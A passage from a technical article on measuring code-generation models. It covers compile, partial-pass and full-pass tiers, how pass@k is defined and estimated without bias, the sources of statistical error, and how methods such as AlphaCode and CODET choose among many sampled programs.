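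One reply is that the strict score is often the one that matters. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of asking for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but a user wants 38, and any partial credit would be arbitrary. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks need every step to succeed, so a sharp rise can be a real property of the task. A payroll program, for instance, may be unusable until it handles every type of contract.

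Another reply is that some jumps remain under a different scoring method. The 2022 paper tried partial-credit scores on three BIG-Bench tasks, and all of them still showed a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the right answer in two multiple-choice exams. This probability can change by any amount, but it began to rise only after the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), questions whether counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic skill at all.

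The most relevant evidence for code comes from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), who kept the strict score and measured it more finely in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and sampled answers to each problem until one or two passed, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. This let them measure success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary evaluation would record as zero.

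On HumanEval, the full-pass rate rose smoothly with model size. Using results from the smaller models, Hu and colleagues predicted that 5.987% of the largest model's attempts would pass, and 5.990% did. For a second set of models, they predicted 4.40% and the result was 4.28%. The gradual progress was therefore visible even under the all-or-nothing rule, though the small number of attempts in a normal evaluation would have hidden it. The largest of these models was tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether the trend continued in larger ones.

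On five of eight tasks that involved unusual patterns, success still accelerated faster than the researchers' formula allowed. They also proved that if each step follows the formula and the success rates multiply, combining several steps can't by itself cause this acceleration. The easy steps improve first, and the hardest step then limits the overall success rate. In a test suite, the hardest tests would likewise come to determine the full-pass rate.

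The dispute has narrowed since 2023. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that the reported cases of emergent abilities might not be real ones, and left open whether language models can have such abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found breaks in several such measures at the same point in training.

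A sudden rise in full passes is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed suddenly. The fraction of tests passed can reveal earlier progress, but it doesn't show when full passes will begin, because the same average fraction can occur with almost any full-pass rate if the suite is large, as the limits above show.

### How fixing builds can lower the test average

An average over compiled attempts can also fall when more programs compile. In the running example, this could happen if someone fixed the build errors in attempts 1 and 2 and each then passed two of the ten tests.

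| Measure | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Compile rate | 80% | 100% |
| Average tests passed, compiled attempts only | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Average tests passed, failed builds as zero | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Full passes | 20% | 20% |

The average among compiled attempts falls although no program got worse, because the two repaired programs score below it and previously didn't count.

The same pattern appears in Yang and colleagues' results for writing single C++ files. Codex could inspect and edit the project, while GPT-5.4 alone had only the prompt. With Codex, the build rate rose from 51.1% (24 files) to 78.7% (37 files) and the full-pass rate from 46.8% to 66.0%, but the average share of tests passed by files that built fell from 99.5% to 91.3%. If the original 24 files still built and did equally well, the 13 additional files passed about 76% of their tests on average. If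 failed builds count as zero, the average instead rises from about 51% to 72%.

A system can score high on this measure even if its code rarely builds. With HCP, a method that trims the project code in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Java functions that passed 99.7% of their tests on average, matching the study's best result for single Java functions. But only 4.7% of its functions built, so the average came from about 11 functions out of 234.

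To avoid this problem, Yang and colleagues checked the significance of differences in the fraction of tests passed using only tasks that built under both conditions. This makes the comparison fair for those tasks but excludes any that built under only one condition. The full-pass rate can be compared over all tasks.

The researchers tested whether writing a whole file helps a model with the individual functions. They extracted each function from the file the model wrote, graded it separately, and compared it with the version the same model had written alone. On 1,891 shared tasks, the full-pass rate rose from 50.1% to 55.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 40.2% to 51.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both increases were statistically significant.

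### Whether the tiers separate kinds of progress

Yang and colleagues read the tiers as stages of competence. In their view, code that builds fits into the project, code that passes a high fraction of the tests has its main behaviour working, and the remaining failures are mostly special cases and project-specific rules. If they are right, the gaps between the tiers show a developer what to improve next.

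The whole-file results partly support this reading. Across all five languages, 132 of Codex's 150 files built, compared with 106 for GPT-5.4 alone, and full passes rose from 83 to 115. Even if all 26 additional builds were full passes, at least six of the 32 additional full passes must have come from files that would have built anyway. Access to the project therefore improved both integration and behaviour. The fraction of tests passed among files that built barely changed, from 97.4% to 97.1%, so it does not reflect either improvement.

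Attempts can also fail to build for reasons unrelated to integration. Claude Code failed to produce a working build for 39 of the 150 files. For 20 of those 39, it produced nothing the harness could evaluate because the agent crashed or exceeded its ten-minute limit. Better knowledge of the project's interfaces might not have prevented these 20 failures.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) sorts failures by type in a study of programs for industrial controllers. Of 6,020 attempts, 2.26% delivered no usable program, 0.25% broke the required interface, 8.65% failed to compile, 0.03% failed when deployed or run, and 12.39% ran but behaved wrongly. The other 76.41% passed. If the study had reported only a compile rate and a full-pass rate, missing programs, broken interfaces and compile failures would probably look the same.

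The division between main behaviour and special cases is harder to defend, because it depends on what each test checks, and an average over the suite doesn't show this. The small failures in GPT-5.4's Java functions are consistent with missed special cases, but also with a suite in which most tests barely use the function, since the harness runs every test that involves it. In Python, the failing functions miss too many tests for special cases to be a likely explanation in general. To settle the question, researchers would have to label the tests by what they check and report the results for each group separately.

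The most informative tier also varies between benchmarks. In *RepoMod-Bench*, every agent built at least 95% of the projects, but the average fraction of tests passed ranged from 30.4% to 48.2%, so the agents differed almost entirely in how their code behaved. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the two best methods with GPT-5.4 were RepoCoder and HCP, and for each of them about 84% of the functions that built passed every test. RepoCoder, which searches the project for code similar to its own first draft, had a higher overall full-pass rate than HCP (71.7% against 68.9%), mainly because more of its functions built. In Kong and colleagues' Android experiment, every app from their own system compiled, so only the tests could reveal faults, and the apps passed 68.3% of their test cases.

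### What makes the tiers comparable

Two studies can use the same names for their tiers and still measure different things. A reader needs at least the following details to compare them:

- what counts as a successful build, and how the harness records a crash, a timeout or a missing program;
- whether the test average includes failed builds as zeros or leaves them out;
- how many tests each task has, and whether the average gives equal weight to tasks or to individual tests;
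- whether the total includes tests that never ran;
- the number of attempts in each tier, so that a reader can recalculate the rates.

Whether a system has any full passes can depend on how tests that never ran are treated. In *CodeTeam*, 85 attempts passed every test that the testing software loaded, but on average those tests made up only 64.16% of the original suite. About 16% of all attempts would be full passes if only the loaded tests counted, but none are when the full suite counts.

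Pass@k can be calculated for whole projects or for single tests. *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (2026) reports both, because a project that passes 99% of its tests would otherwise count only as a failure. A pass@1 of 75% for single tests means that a typical test has a three in four chance of passing, but it is weak evidence of how often a whole project works.

Benchmarks for changes to existing software should also separate the tests that the change is meant to fix from those that already passed. *WideSWE* (2026) does this for changes that affect several repositories. In one experiment, the system passed 81.52% of 2,532 tests for the requested changes and 98.63% of 18,051 older tests. The pooled pass rate is 96.5%, which mostly reflects code that already worked. In another experiment, an agent using Gemini passed 97.18% of the older tests but only 8.67% of the new ones.

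## How pass@k is defined and estimated

The tier rates describe a single attempt, while pass@k describes what happens when a model gets several. Suppose each attempt at a problem passes every test with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one passes is

pass@k for one problem = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

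A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this value over all its problems. The table shows the formula's results for the three HumanEval problems for which Chen and colleagues report Codex's chance of passing in one attempt.

| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

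The formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. Applying it to the average chance of 36% would give a pass@10 of 99%. The correct figure is 63%, because extra attempts barely help on the hardest problem. The same error would occur on the whole benchmark, where the largest Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8%. Applying the formula to that average would give a pass@10 of 97%, but the measured figure was 46.8%.

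### Counting groups of attempts

Nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k from a sample. The simplest way is to generate exactly k programs per problem and check whether any of them passes. This is right on average but noisy, because each problem scores either 0 or 1. In the running example with k = 3, attempts 1 to 3 contain no full pass and would score 0, while attempts 8 to 10 contain two and would score 1.

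Chen and colleagues instead generate n attempts, usually many more than k, and average over every group of k that they could have drawn from them. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from n. If c attempts pass, n − c fail, and C(n − c, k) of the groups consist entirely of failures. The estimate is the share of groups that contain at least one pass:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

In the running example, two of the ten attempts pass every test. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain only failures, so the estimated pass@3 is 64/120, or about 0.53. If fewer than k attempts fail, every group contains a pass and the estimate is 1.

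### Why the estimate is right on average

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove this for pass@k with a short argument:

1. Choose any k of the n attempts before looking at the results. They are k independent attempts, so the chance that at least one passes is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k.
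2. Score the group 1 if it contains a pass and 0 if it does not. Its expected score is then also 1 − (1 − p)^k.
3. The estimator is the average of these scores over all possible groups. Every group has the same expected score, so their average has it too.

The groups overlap, which makes their scores depend on one another, but this doesn't change the expected value of an average.

Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. The probability that exactly i of the n attempts pass is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). The expected share of groups with no pass is therefore the sum, for i from 0 to n − k, of

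[C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i).

Writing out the factorials shows that C(n − i, k) C(n, i) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i). Taking (1 − p)^k outside the sum leaves

(1 − p)^k × Σᵢ C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i).

The remaining sum adds the probabilities of every possible number of passes in n − k attempts, so it equals 1. The expected share of groups with no pass is therefore (1 − p)^k, which matches the definition.

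Both proofs assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. An agent that reads the errors from one attempt before starting the next breaks this assumption. Researchers also have to fix the number of attempts, n, in advance, because stopping at the first attempt that passes would distort the count.

Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when n is smaller than k. The expected value of anything calculated from n pass-or-fail results is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, but pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which has degree k. So ten attempts can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@100 without further assumptions.

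### Why the shortcut is too low

A tempting shortcut is to replace p in the definition with the observed pass rate, c/n. This "plug-in" formula is

1 − (1 − c/n)^k,

which gives 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49, for full passes in the running example. It is equivalent to drawing k attempts from the sample and putting each one back before the next draw. The same attempt can come up twice, which leaves fewer distinct chances to find a pass.

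If p were exactly 0.2, the true pass@3 would be 0.49, and the plug-in formula would give that value when two of ten samples passed. But the number of passes varies between sets of ten samples. With three passes the plug-in estimate would be 0.17 higher, and with one pass it would be 0.22 lower. Because missing passes lower the estimate more than extra passes raise it, the plug-in estimate averages only 0.45 over all possible results, while the unbiased estimator averages 0.49.

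The error shrinks as n grows. For the same model, the plug-in estimate of pass@3 averages 0.37 with three attempts, 0.45 with ten and 0.48 with a hundred. A model could appear to improve just because researchers sampled it more often. Chen and colleagues found that some error remains even when n is more than five times k.

*QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, rejects the plug-in formula because of its "excessive variance". The formula's bias is a stronger objection, since Chen and colleagues note that the unbiased estimator may have slightly higher variance than the plug-in formula when n is small.

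### Calculating it

The numbers in the formula become very large. C(200, 100), for example, has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues avoid this by cancelling common factors, which turns the share of groups with no pass into a product of c terms. In Python:

```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    if n - c < k:
        return 1.0
    all_fail = 1.0
    for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
        all_fail *= 1 - k / i
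    return 1 - all_fail
```

For the running example, the loop multiplies 1 − 3/9 by 1 − 3/10 to get 0.467, and the function returns 0.533. A benchmark score is the average of the function's results over all problems.

### The three tiers

The same function works for any tier if c is the number of attempts that reach it.

| Tier | Attempts that reach it | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
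| Compile | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial pass | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full pass | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The estimates for the lower tiers reach 1 at a smaller k because more attempts succeed at them. Each estimate is exactly 1 once k exceeds the number of attempts that miss the tier, and two attempts miss compiling, four miss a partial pass and eight miss a full pass. Even when the estimate is 1, new attempts can all fail. If the true full-pass rate is 0.2, nine new attempts will all fail 13% of the time.

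A large k can therefore narrow the gap between systems at the lower tiers, as in SolContractEval, where GPT-4o almost caught up with Claude on compile@5. For full passes, a larger k can widen the gap. Suppose one system passes every test in 5% of its attempts at each problem and another does so in 10%. The gap grows from five points at k = 1 to 18 points at k = 5 (23% against 41%). On an easier benchmark, both full-pass scores would approach 100% and the gap would shrink.

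Researchers comparing how often systems produce code that compiles should therefore report compile@1, even if they use a larger k for full passes. Compile@k is still useful at large k if it levels off below 100%, because this means that for some problems the system almost never produces code that compiles.

### The best attempt and the best result on each test

Pass@k is easy to confuse with two other scores for a group of attempts. One is the expected test pass fraction of the best attempt. To estimate it, sort the n fractions from lowest to highest, f₁ to fₙ, and calculate

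[C(k − 1, k − 1) fₖ + C(k, k − 1) fₖ₊₁ + … + C(n − 1, k − 1) fₙ] / C(n, k).

The weight on fᵢ is the number of groups in which attempt i is the best, since the other k − 1 members must come from the i − 1 attempts below it. Walder and Karkhanis prove that this estimator is also unbiased. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the estimated quantity Best-of-k, and *ProofOptimizer* (2025) calls it max@k. When every score is 0 or 1, this quantity equals pass@k.

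In the running example, four attempts, including the failed builds, have a fraction of zero. The other six have fractions of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, and for k = 3 their weights are 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 and 36. The weighted sum is 101.7, and dividing by 120 gives 0.85. This is much higher than the pass@3 of 0.53 because it gives credit to programs that pass only some of the tests. In the 56 groups without a full pass, the best attempt passes 67% of the tests on average.

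The other score applies pass@k to each test separately. If cₜ of the n attempts pass test t, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes it is 1 − C(n − cₜ, k) / C(n, k), and the score is the average over all tests. It measures how much of the test suite the attempts cover together. Suppose there are two attempts, and one passes only the first half of the tests while the other passes only the second half. Together they pass every test, so the per-test pass@2 is 100%. The best test fraction is 50%, and the ordinary pass@2 is zero because neither attempt passes all the tests.

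In the running example, the per-test pass@3 depends on which tests each attempt passes. It is 0.85, the same as the best fraction, if the weaker attempts pass only tests that the stronger ones also pass. It is 0.88 if the failures are spread as evenly as possible.

### Counting tests as attempts

*Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* reports a per-test pass@k that differs from the standard score because it counts tests instead of generated samples. The paper's system, ARTHUR, uses AI agents to rewrite old Java applications for a modern framework. In each of three experiments, it produced one version of each of eight projects. For the per-test scores, the researchers set n to the total number of tests across the projects and c to the number that passed.

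In the second experiment, 814 of 1,238 tests passed, which gave a pass@1 of 65.75%, a pass@3 of 96.00% and a pass@5 of 99.53%. Here, pass@3 is the chance that three tests chosen at random from a single set of results include at least one that passed. The study interprets it as the chance of passing a given test in three attempts at the same project, but there were no repeated attempts, so the data can't show whether another try would pass the failed tests.

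The project scores have the same fault. In the first experiment, five of the eight projects passed every test, and the study reports a pass@3 of 98.21%. That figure is the chance that three different projects chosen at random include at least one of the five successes. If the five always pass and the other three always fail, the true pass@3 is 62.5%, and so is pass@k for any other k.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say it is a category error to use the number of tests as n in the pass@k formula. The tests in one submission all run the same program, so they are not independent attempts. In their example, one submission passes four of ten tests and another passes two of five. Neither program works, and both pass 40% of their tests, but the mistaken calculation gives them pass@5 scores of 0.976 and 1.000.

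They also simulated eight attempts by each of three invented agents at ten tasks. The mistaken scores were between 0.96 and 0.98, while the correct ones were between 0.00 and 0.13. The simulation shows how large the error can be, but not how common it is. Jiang and colleagues call the correct version "reliability@k", but it is ordinary pass@k. The name is confusing because a model can score well on it and still fail most of its attempts.

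### Random error on one problem

Even the correct estimator can be far off for a single problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give its exact variance. If h(c) is the estimate after c passes, the variance is

Σ h(c)² C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c) − [1 − (1 − p)^k]²,

where the sum runs over every c from 0 to n. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the random error. For a problem with p = 0.2, the true pass@3 is 0.49, and the standard error depends on n as follows:

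| Attempts drawn (n) | Standard error of pass@3 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.08 |

The error is largest when n equals k, because there is only one group of k attempts and the estimate has to be 0 or 1. When n is not much larger than k, a single lucky pass can still change the result a great deal, because one pass gives an estimate of k/n. In *What is pass@k evaluation metric?* (2025), a blog post, one pass in 200 attempts raises pass@100 from 0 to 0.5. With 500 attempts, one pass raises it only to 0.2.

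*QuestA* uses at least 2k attempts for this reason. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of how language models explore different answers, recommends between 2k and 4k. It calculates worst-case 95% margins of 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points for its two settings on MBPP, where much of the error averages out over 974 problems. With 50 problems and the same number of attempts at each, the margins would be more than four times as wide.

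### Variation between problems

A benchmark is also only a sample of the problems that researchers could have chosen. For M problems with n attempts each, Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average pass rate is

(τ² + v/n) / M.

Here τ² is the variance of p across problems, and v is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. Adding problems reduces both terms, but adding attempts per problem reduces only v/n. With one attempt at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.9 points, so a 95% interval extends almost eight points either way.

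Treating repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks makes a score look too precise. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and got an average pass rate of 0.48. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 0.025.

Two common methods avoid this mistake. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) calculates pass@k for each problem and then bases the standard error on how much those values differ. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a bootstrap on its new benchmark of business tasks. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a random set of tasks, allowing repeats, keeps all 20 attempts for each task drawn and recalculates the score. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval.

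Both methods estimate how well a system would do on new problems of the same kind. For performance on the existing problems alone, τ² drops out, and enough attempts can make the interval as narrow as desired. Neither method corrects for a benchmark whose problems are unlike the ones users care about.

### When few or no attempts pass

If a model fails all ten attempts at a problem, the estimated p is zero, and the variance formula gives a standard error of zero. This is misleading, because a model with a 25% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

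Scorio, a software library for evaluating models, offers a Bayesian interval that avoids this. By default, it starts with every value of p equally likely, then updates those probabilities using the observed passes and failures. For the running example, this gives a pass@3 estimate of 0.55 with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.92, so ten attempts at one problem provide very little information about its pass@3.

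The starting assumption has a large effect when n is small. A problem with no passes in ten attempts gets a pass@3 of 0.21, which could greatly inflate scores on a benchmark where most problems are nearly impossible for the model. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of success rates from all the problems together, and use it to improve the estimate for a problem with few attempts. This requires fewer attempts, but the estimates depend on how well the assumed shape of the distribution fits the benchmark.

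### Why one run per task is too few

Agent runs are expensive, so researchers often run an agent once per task and report the share of tasks solved as pass@1. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much such scores vary. They tested three open models on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, 60,000 runs in all.

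For each combination of model and scaffold, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B on the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 23.9%, but its scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, and someone who ran it once could have reported any of them. The range overstates the typical error because it compares the two most extreme runs. The standard deviation is a better guide, and it was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

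Even with the temperature set to zero, the same agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Small rounding differences in the hardware's calculations can change which token is the most probable. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. The model then searched a single file in one run and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

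Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With the median standard deviation, each agent needs:

- 2 runs to detect an improvement of five points;
- 9 runs to detect an improvement of two points;
- 36 runs to detect an improvement of one point.

Many published improvements are only two or three points, so a single run of each agent is weak evidence for them. One run of each can be enough to show a difference of ten points. These figures cover only the randomness between runs on the same 500 problems, and predictions for other problems would be more uncertain.

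Repeated runs also let researchers estimate pass@k for larger k. Across the 12 combinations, pass@5 was up to 24.9 points higher than pass@1. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

### What to report with a score

To interpret or reproduce a pass@k score, a reader needs to know:

- k, and the number of attempts per problem, n;
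- the temperature and other sampling settings;
- the tier that counts as success;
- the test suite and its version (HumanEval or HumanEval+, for example);
- what counts as one attempt;
- the interval, and whether it applies only to these problems or to new ones as well.

Researchers should state n, the number of attempts per problem, even for pass@1. *PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024) notes that n varies widely between papers. The evaluation of StarCoder, an open code model, used 200 attempts per problem for open models but only 20 for models available through a paid service. The unbiased estimator makes such scores comparable on average, but those based on 20 attempts are less precise.

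Temperature can change a model's score by more than the differences researchers want to measure. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests with the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Temperature made no significant difference for another model, Devstral-2.

For agents, a description of one attempt should include the scaffold, the instructions, the time limit and whether the agent could run tests and revise its code. It should also specify whether a crashed run counts as a failure or is replaced. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. Jiang and colleagues tested two agents that both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in the name their instructions gave them. Their pass@5 scores were 0.99 and 0.79, though on only ten problems.

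The k attempts may not even come from the same agent. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), which compares debugging tools for agents, defines a "cross-pass@k" in which each of k different agents makes one attempt. If agent m passes cₘ of its n runs on a task, the estimate is

1 − (1 − c₁/n) × (1 − c₂/n) × … × (1 − cₖ/n).

If one agent passes two of its ten runs and another passes five of its ten, their cross-pass@2 is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. This formula has the same form as the plug-in formula but is unbiased, because each factor comes from a separate set of runs. Cross-pass@2 measures how well a team of different agents covers the tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the pass@2 of a single agent.

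## What pass@k shows about search

A programmer who asks a model for ten programs usually wants to keep only one. Pass@10 is the chance that the program they keep passes, assuming they always pick a passing program when there is one. In the running example, pass@3 for full passes is 0.53, while a random pick from three attempts has a 0.20 chance of passing. Real methods of choosing usually fall between these two figures.

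To reach the pass@k score in practice, a user needs:

- a checker that is available when the model writes the programs;
- a checker that is right about which programs work;
- enough time and money for k attempts.

Mathematical proofs written in the language Lean meet the first two conditions, because anyone can run Lean's proof checker and it accepts only valid proofs. Ordinary programming often meets neither. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan note in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that human-written tests are rarely available in real use. A developer with a new bug report can run the project's existing tests, but usually nobody has written a test that would confirm the fix.

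### Choosing the likeliest of 100 programs

Coverage, which pass@k estimates, is the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. Selection means choosing one attempt to submit without seeing the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between them in 2021 with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct stand-alone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and the researchers kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. At least one of the 100 programs passed the hidden tests for 77.5% of the problems. So for a third of the problems, at least one program passed but the selected one failed.

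Averaging per token matters because every extra token lowers a program's total probability, so ranking by the total favours short programs. Ranking by the total sometimes did slightly worse than a random pick. The researchers also trained a model to write descriptions of programs, and ranked each program by the probability this model gave the original problem description. This ranking did better than a random pick but no better than ranking by average log-probability.

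The 37.7% was probably measured at temperature zero, which the researchers used for single attempts. They drew the 100 programs at temperature 0.8, where a single attempt passed only 32.2% of the time. Ranking by likelihood therefore added about 12 points over a random pick from programs drawn at the same temperature.

### Why the best temperature depends on k

A small example shows why low temperatures suit single attempts and higher ones suit many. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the first token of each program commits the model to a right or a wrong method. At temperature 1, the model chooses the right method 70% of the time on problem A and 10% of the time on problem B. Applying the temperature formula to these probabilities gives:

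| Temperature | Chance per attempt, A | Chance per attempt, B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 0.002% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 74.3% | 6.0% | 40% | 99.9% |

Raising the temperature lowers pass@1 by nine points because the model gets problem A wrong more often. With 100 attempts this loss disappears, since some attempt at A will almost certainly succeed at either temperature, and the higher temperature takes problem B from nearly impossible to nearly certain to be solved. The temperature can still be too high, because random errors will eventually spoil programs that use the right method.

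### Public tests as the judge

A system can check its programs against the worked examples in a problem statement. Each APPS problem includes three such examples. For each problem, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs from Codex, kept those that passed all three examples and calculated pass@1 among them.

| APPS level | One attempt | One attempt that passes the examples | Any of 1,000 attempts |
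|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 22.78% | 25.02% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.64% | 3.70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.04% | 3.23% |

Filtering closed about 90% of the gap between submitting one attempt and having a perfect judge choose among many on the introductory and competition problems, and 70% on the interview problems. This is far better than ranking by likelihood did on HumanEval. The result may overstate how well filtering works, because many APPS problems have only two or three hidden tests, and a program that passes three examples may need to do little more to pass them.

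### AlphaCode's limit on submissions

Programming contests penalise wrong submissions, so a contestant can't simply submit a thousand programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this limit with n@k, the share of problems a system solves if it writes k programs and submits only n of them to the hidden tests. Pass@k is the special case in which the system submits all k, so it is an upper limit on n@k. The paper mostly reports 10@k.

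AlphaCode chooses its ten submissions as follows:

1. It writes up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the prompts include random topic labels and difficulty ratings.
2. It runs the programs on the examples in the problem statement, which removes about 99% of them. For about 10% of problems, no program survives.
3. A separate model invents more inputs. The right outputs for these are unknown, so the system only groups together programs that give the same outputs.
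4. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

Starting with the largest group worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. Without filtering, generating more programs would not help, since ten picked at random from a million are no more likely to include a correct one than ten picked from a thousand.

With its largest model, AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the validation problems when it generated 1,000 programs for each, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. The last 900,000 programs per problem added 2.4 points. Grouping the programs helped more as their number grew. For a smaller model, it made almost no difference at 1,000 programs but raised the score from 24.2% to 28.4% at a million, which was still far below what a perfect judge would have achieved.

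Li and colleagues also entered AlphaCode in simulated versions of ten recent contests. With at most ten submissions per problem, it ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants. Without the limit, it ranked on average in the top 48.8%, but the average number of submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8.

### Tests written by the model

When a task comes with no examples, the model can write its own tests, but it may misunderstand the task in the same way in both the tests and the programs. In *CODET*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this risk by looking for agreement between many programs and many tests. Their method groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass, and submits a program from the highest-scoring group. For example, a group of two programs that pass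 the same three tests scores 6, while a lone program that passes four tests scores 4.

The table gives the results for a later Codex model, code-davinci-002.

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | One attempt | Chosen by CODET | Any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| APPS, introductory | 50 | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% |
| APPS, interview | 50 | 5.1% | 8.1% | 23.0% |
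| APPS, competition | 50 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| CodeContests | 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% |

CODET closed 42% of the gap on HumanEval, but only 4% on the APPS competition problems and 11% on CodeContests, the set of contest problems built for AlphaCode. On hard problems, correct programs are rarer and the model's tests are probably worse, so there is less agreement to find.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus*, found that when a program failed a test written by a model, the test was often wrong. Their alternative runs all the candidate programs on the same inputs, without needing expected outputs, and picks the one whose outputs agree most with the others'. With 11 candidates from GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, this single pick achieved 94.7% of the pass@11 score. But HumanEval was fairly easy for GPT-3.5, so the candidates often included enough correct programs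 to agree with one another.

### 250 attempts at each bug

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage over far more attempts than most evaluations use. On SWE-bench Lite, one of their five benchmarks, they gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software for searching and editing a project and ran it 250 times on each problem, starting from scratch each time. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts.

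The researchers compared the 56% with the 43% achieved by the best system of the time that submitted only one patch per problem. The 56% score relied on hidden tests to find the correct patch among 250. The comparison shows how often a weaker model can produce a correct patch within that many attempts, but a developer without those tests could not expect to fix 56% of the bugs.

For 11.3% of the problems, the hidden tests could pass a patch on one run and fail the same patch on another, so more attempts meant more chances to pass by luck. Brown and colleagues found similar results after excluding those problems.

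Several attempts with a cheap model can cost less than one with an expensive model. At 2024 prices, five DeepSeek attempts at every problem cost $10.80 and covered 29.6% of the problems. One attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. At the same price per attempt, all 250 DeepSeek attempts would cost about $540. The better model size also depends on the task. For a fixed amount of computation, a small Llama 3 model always had better coverage than a larger one on maths problems, but the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests.

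Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often follows the curve

c ≈ exp(a k^b),

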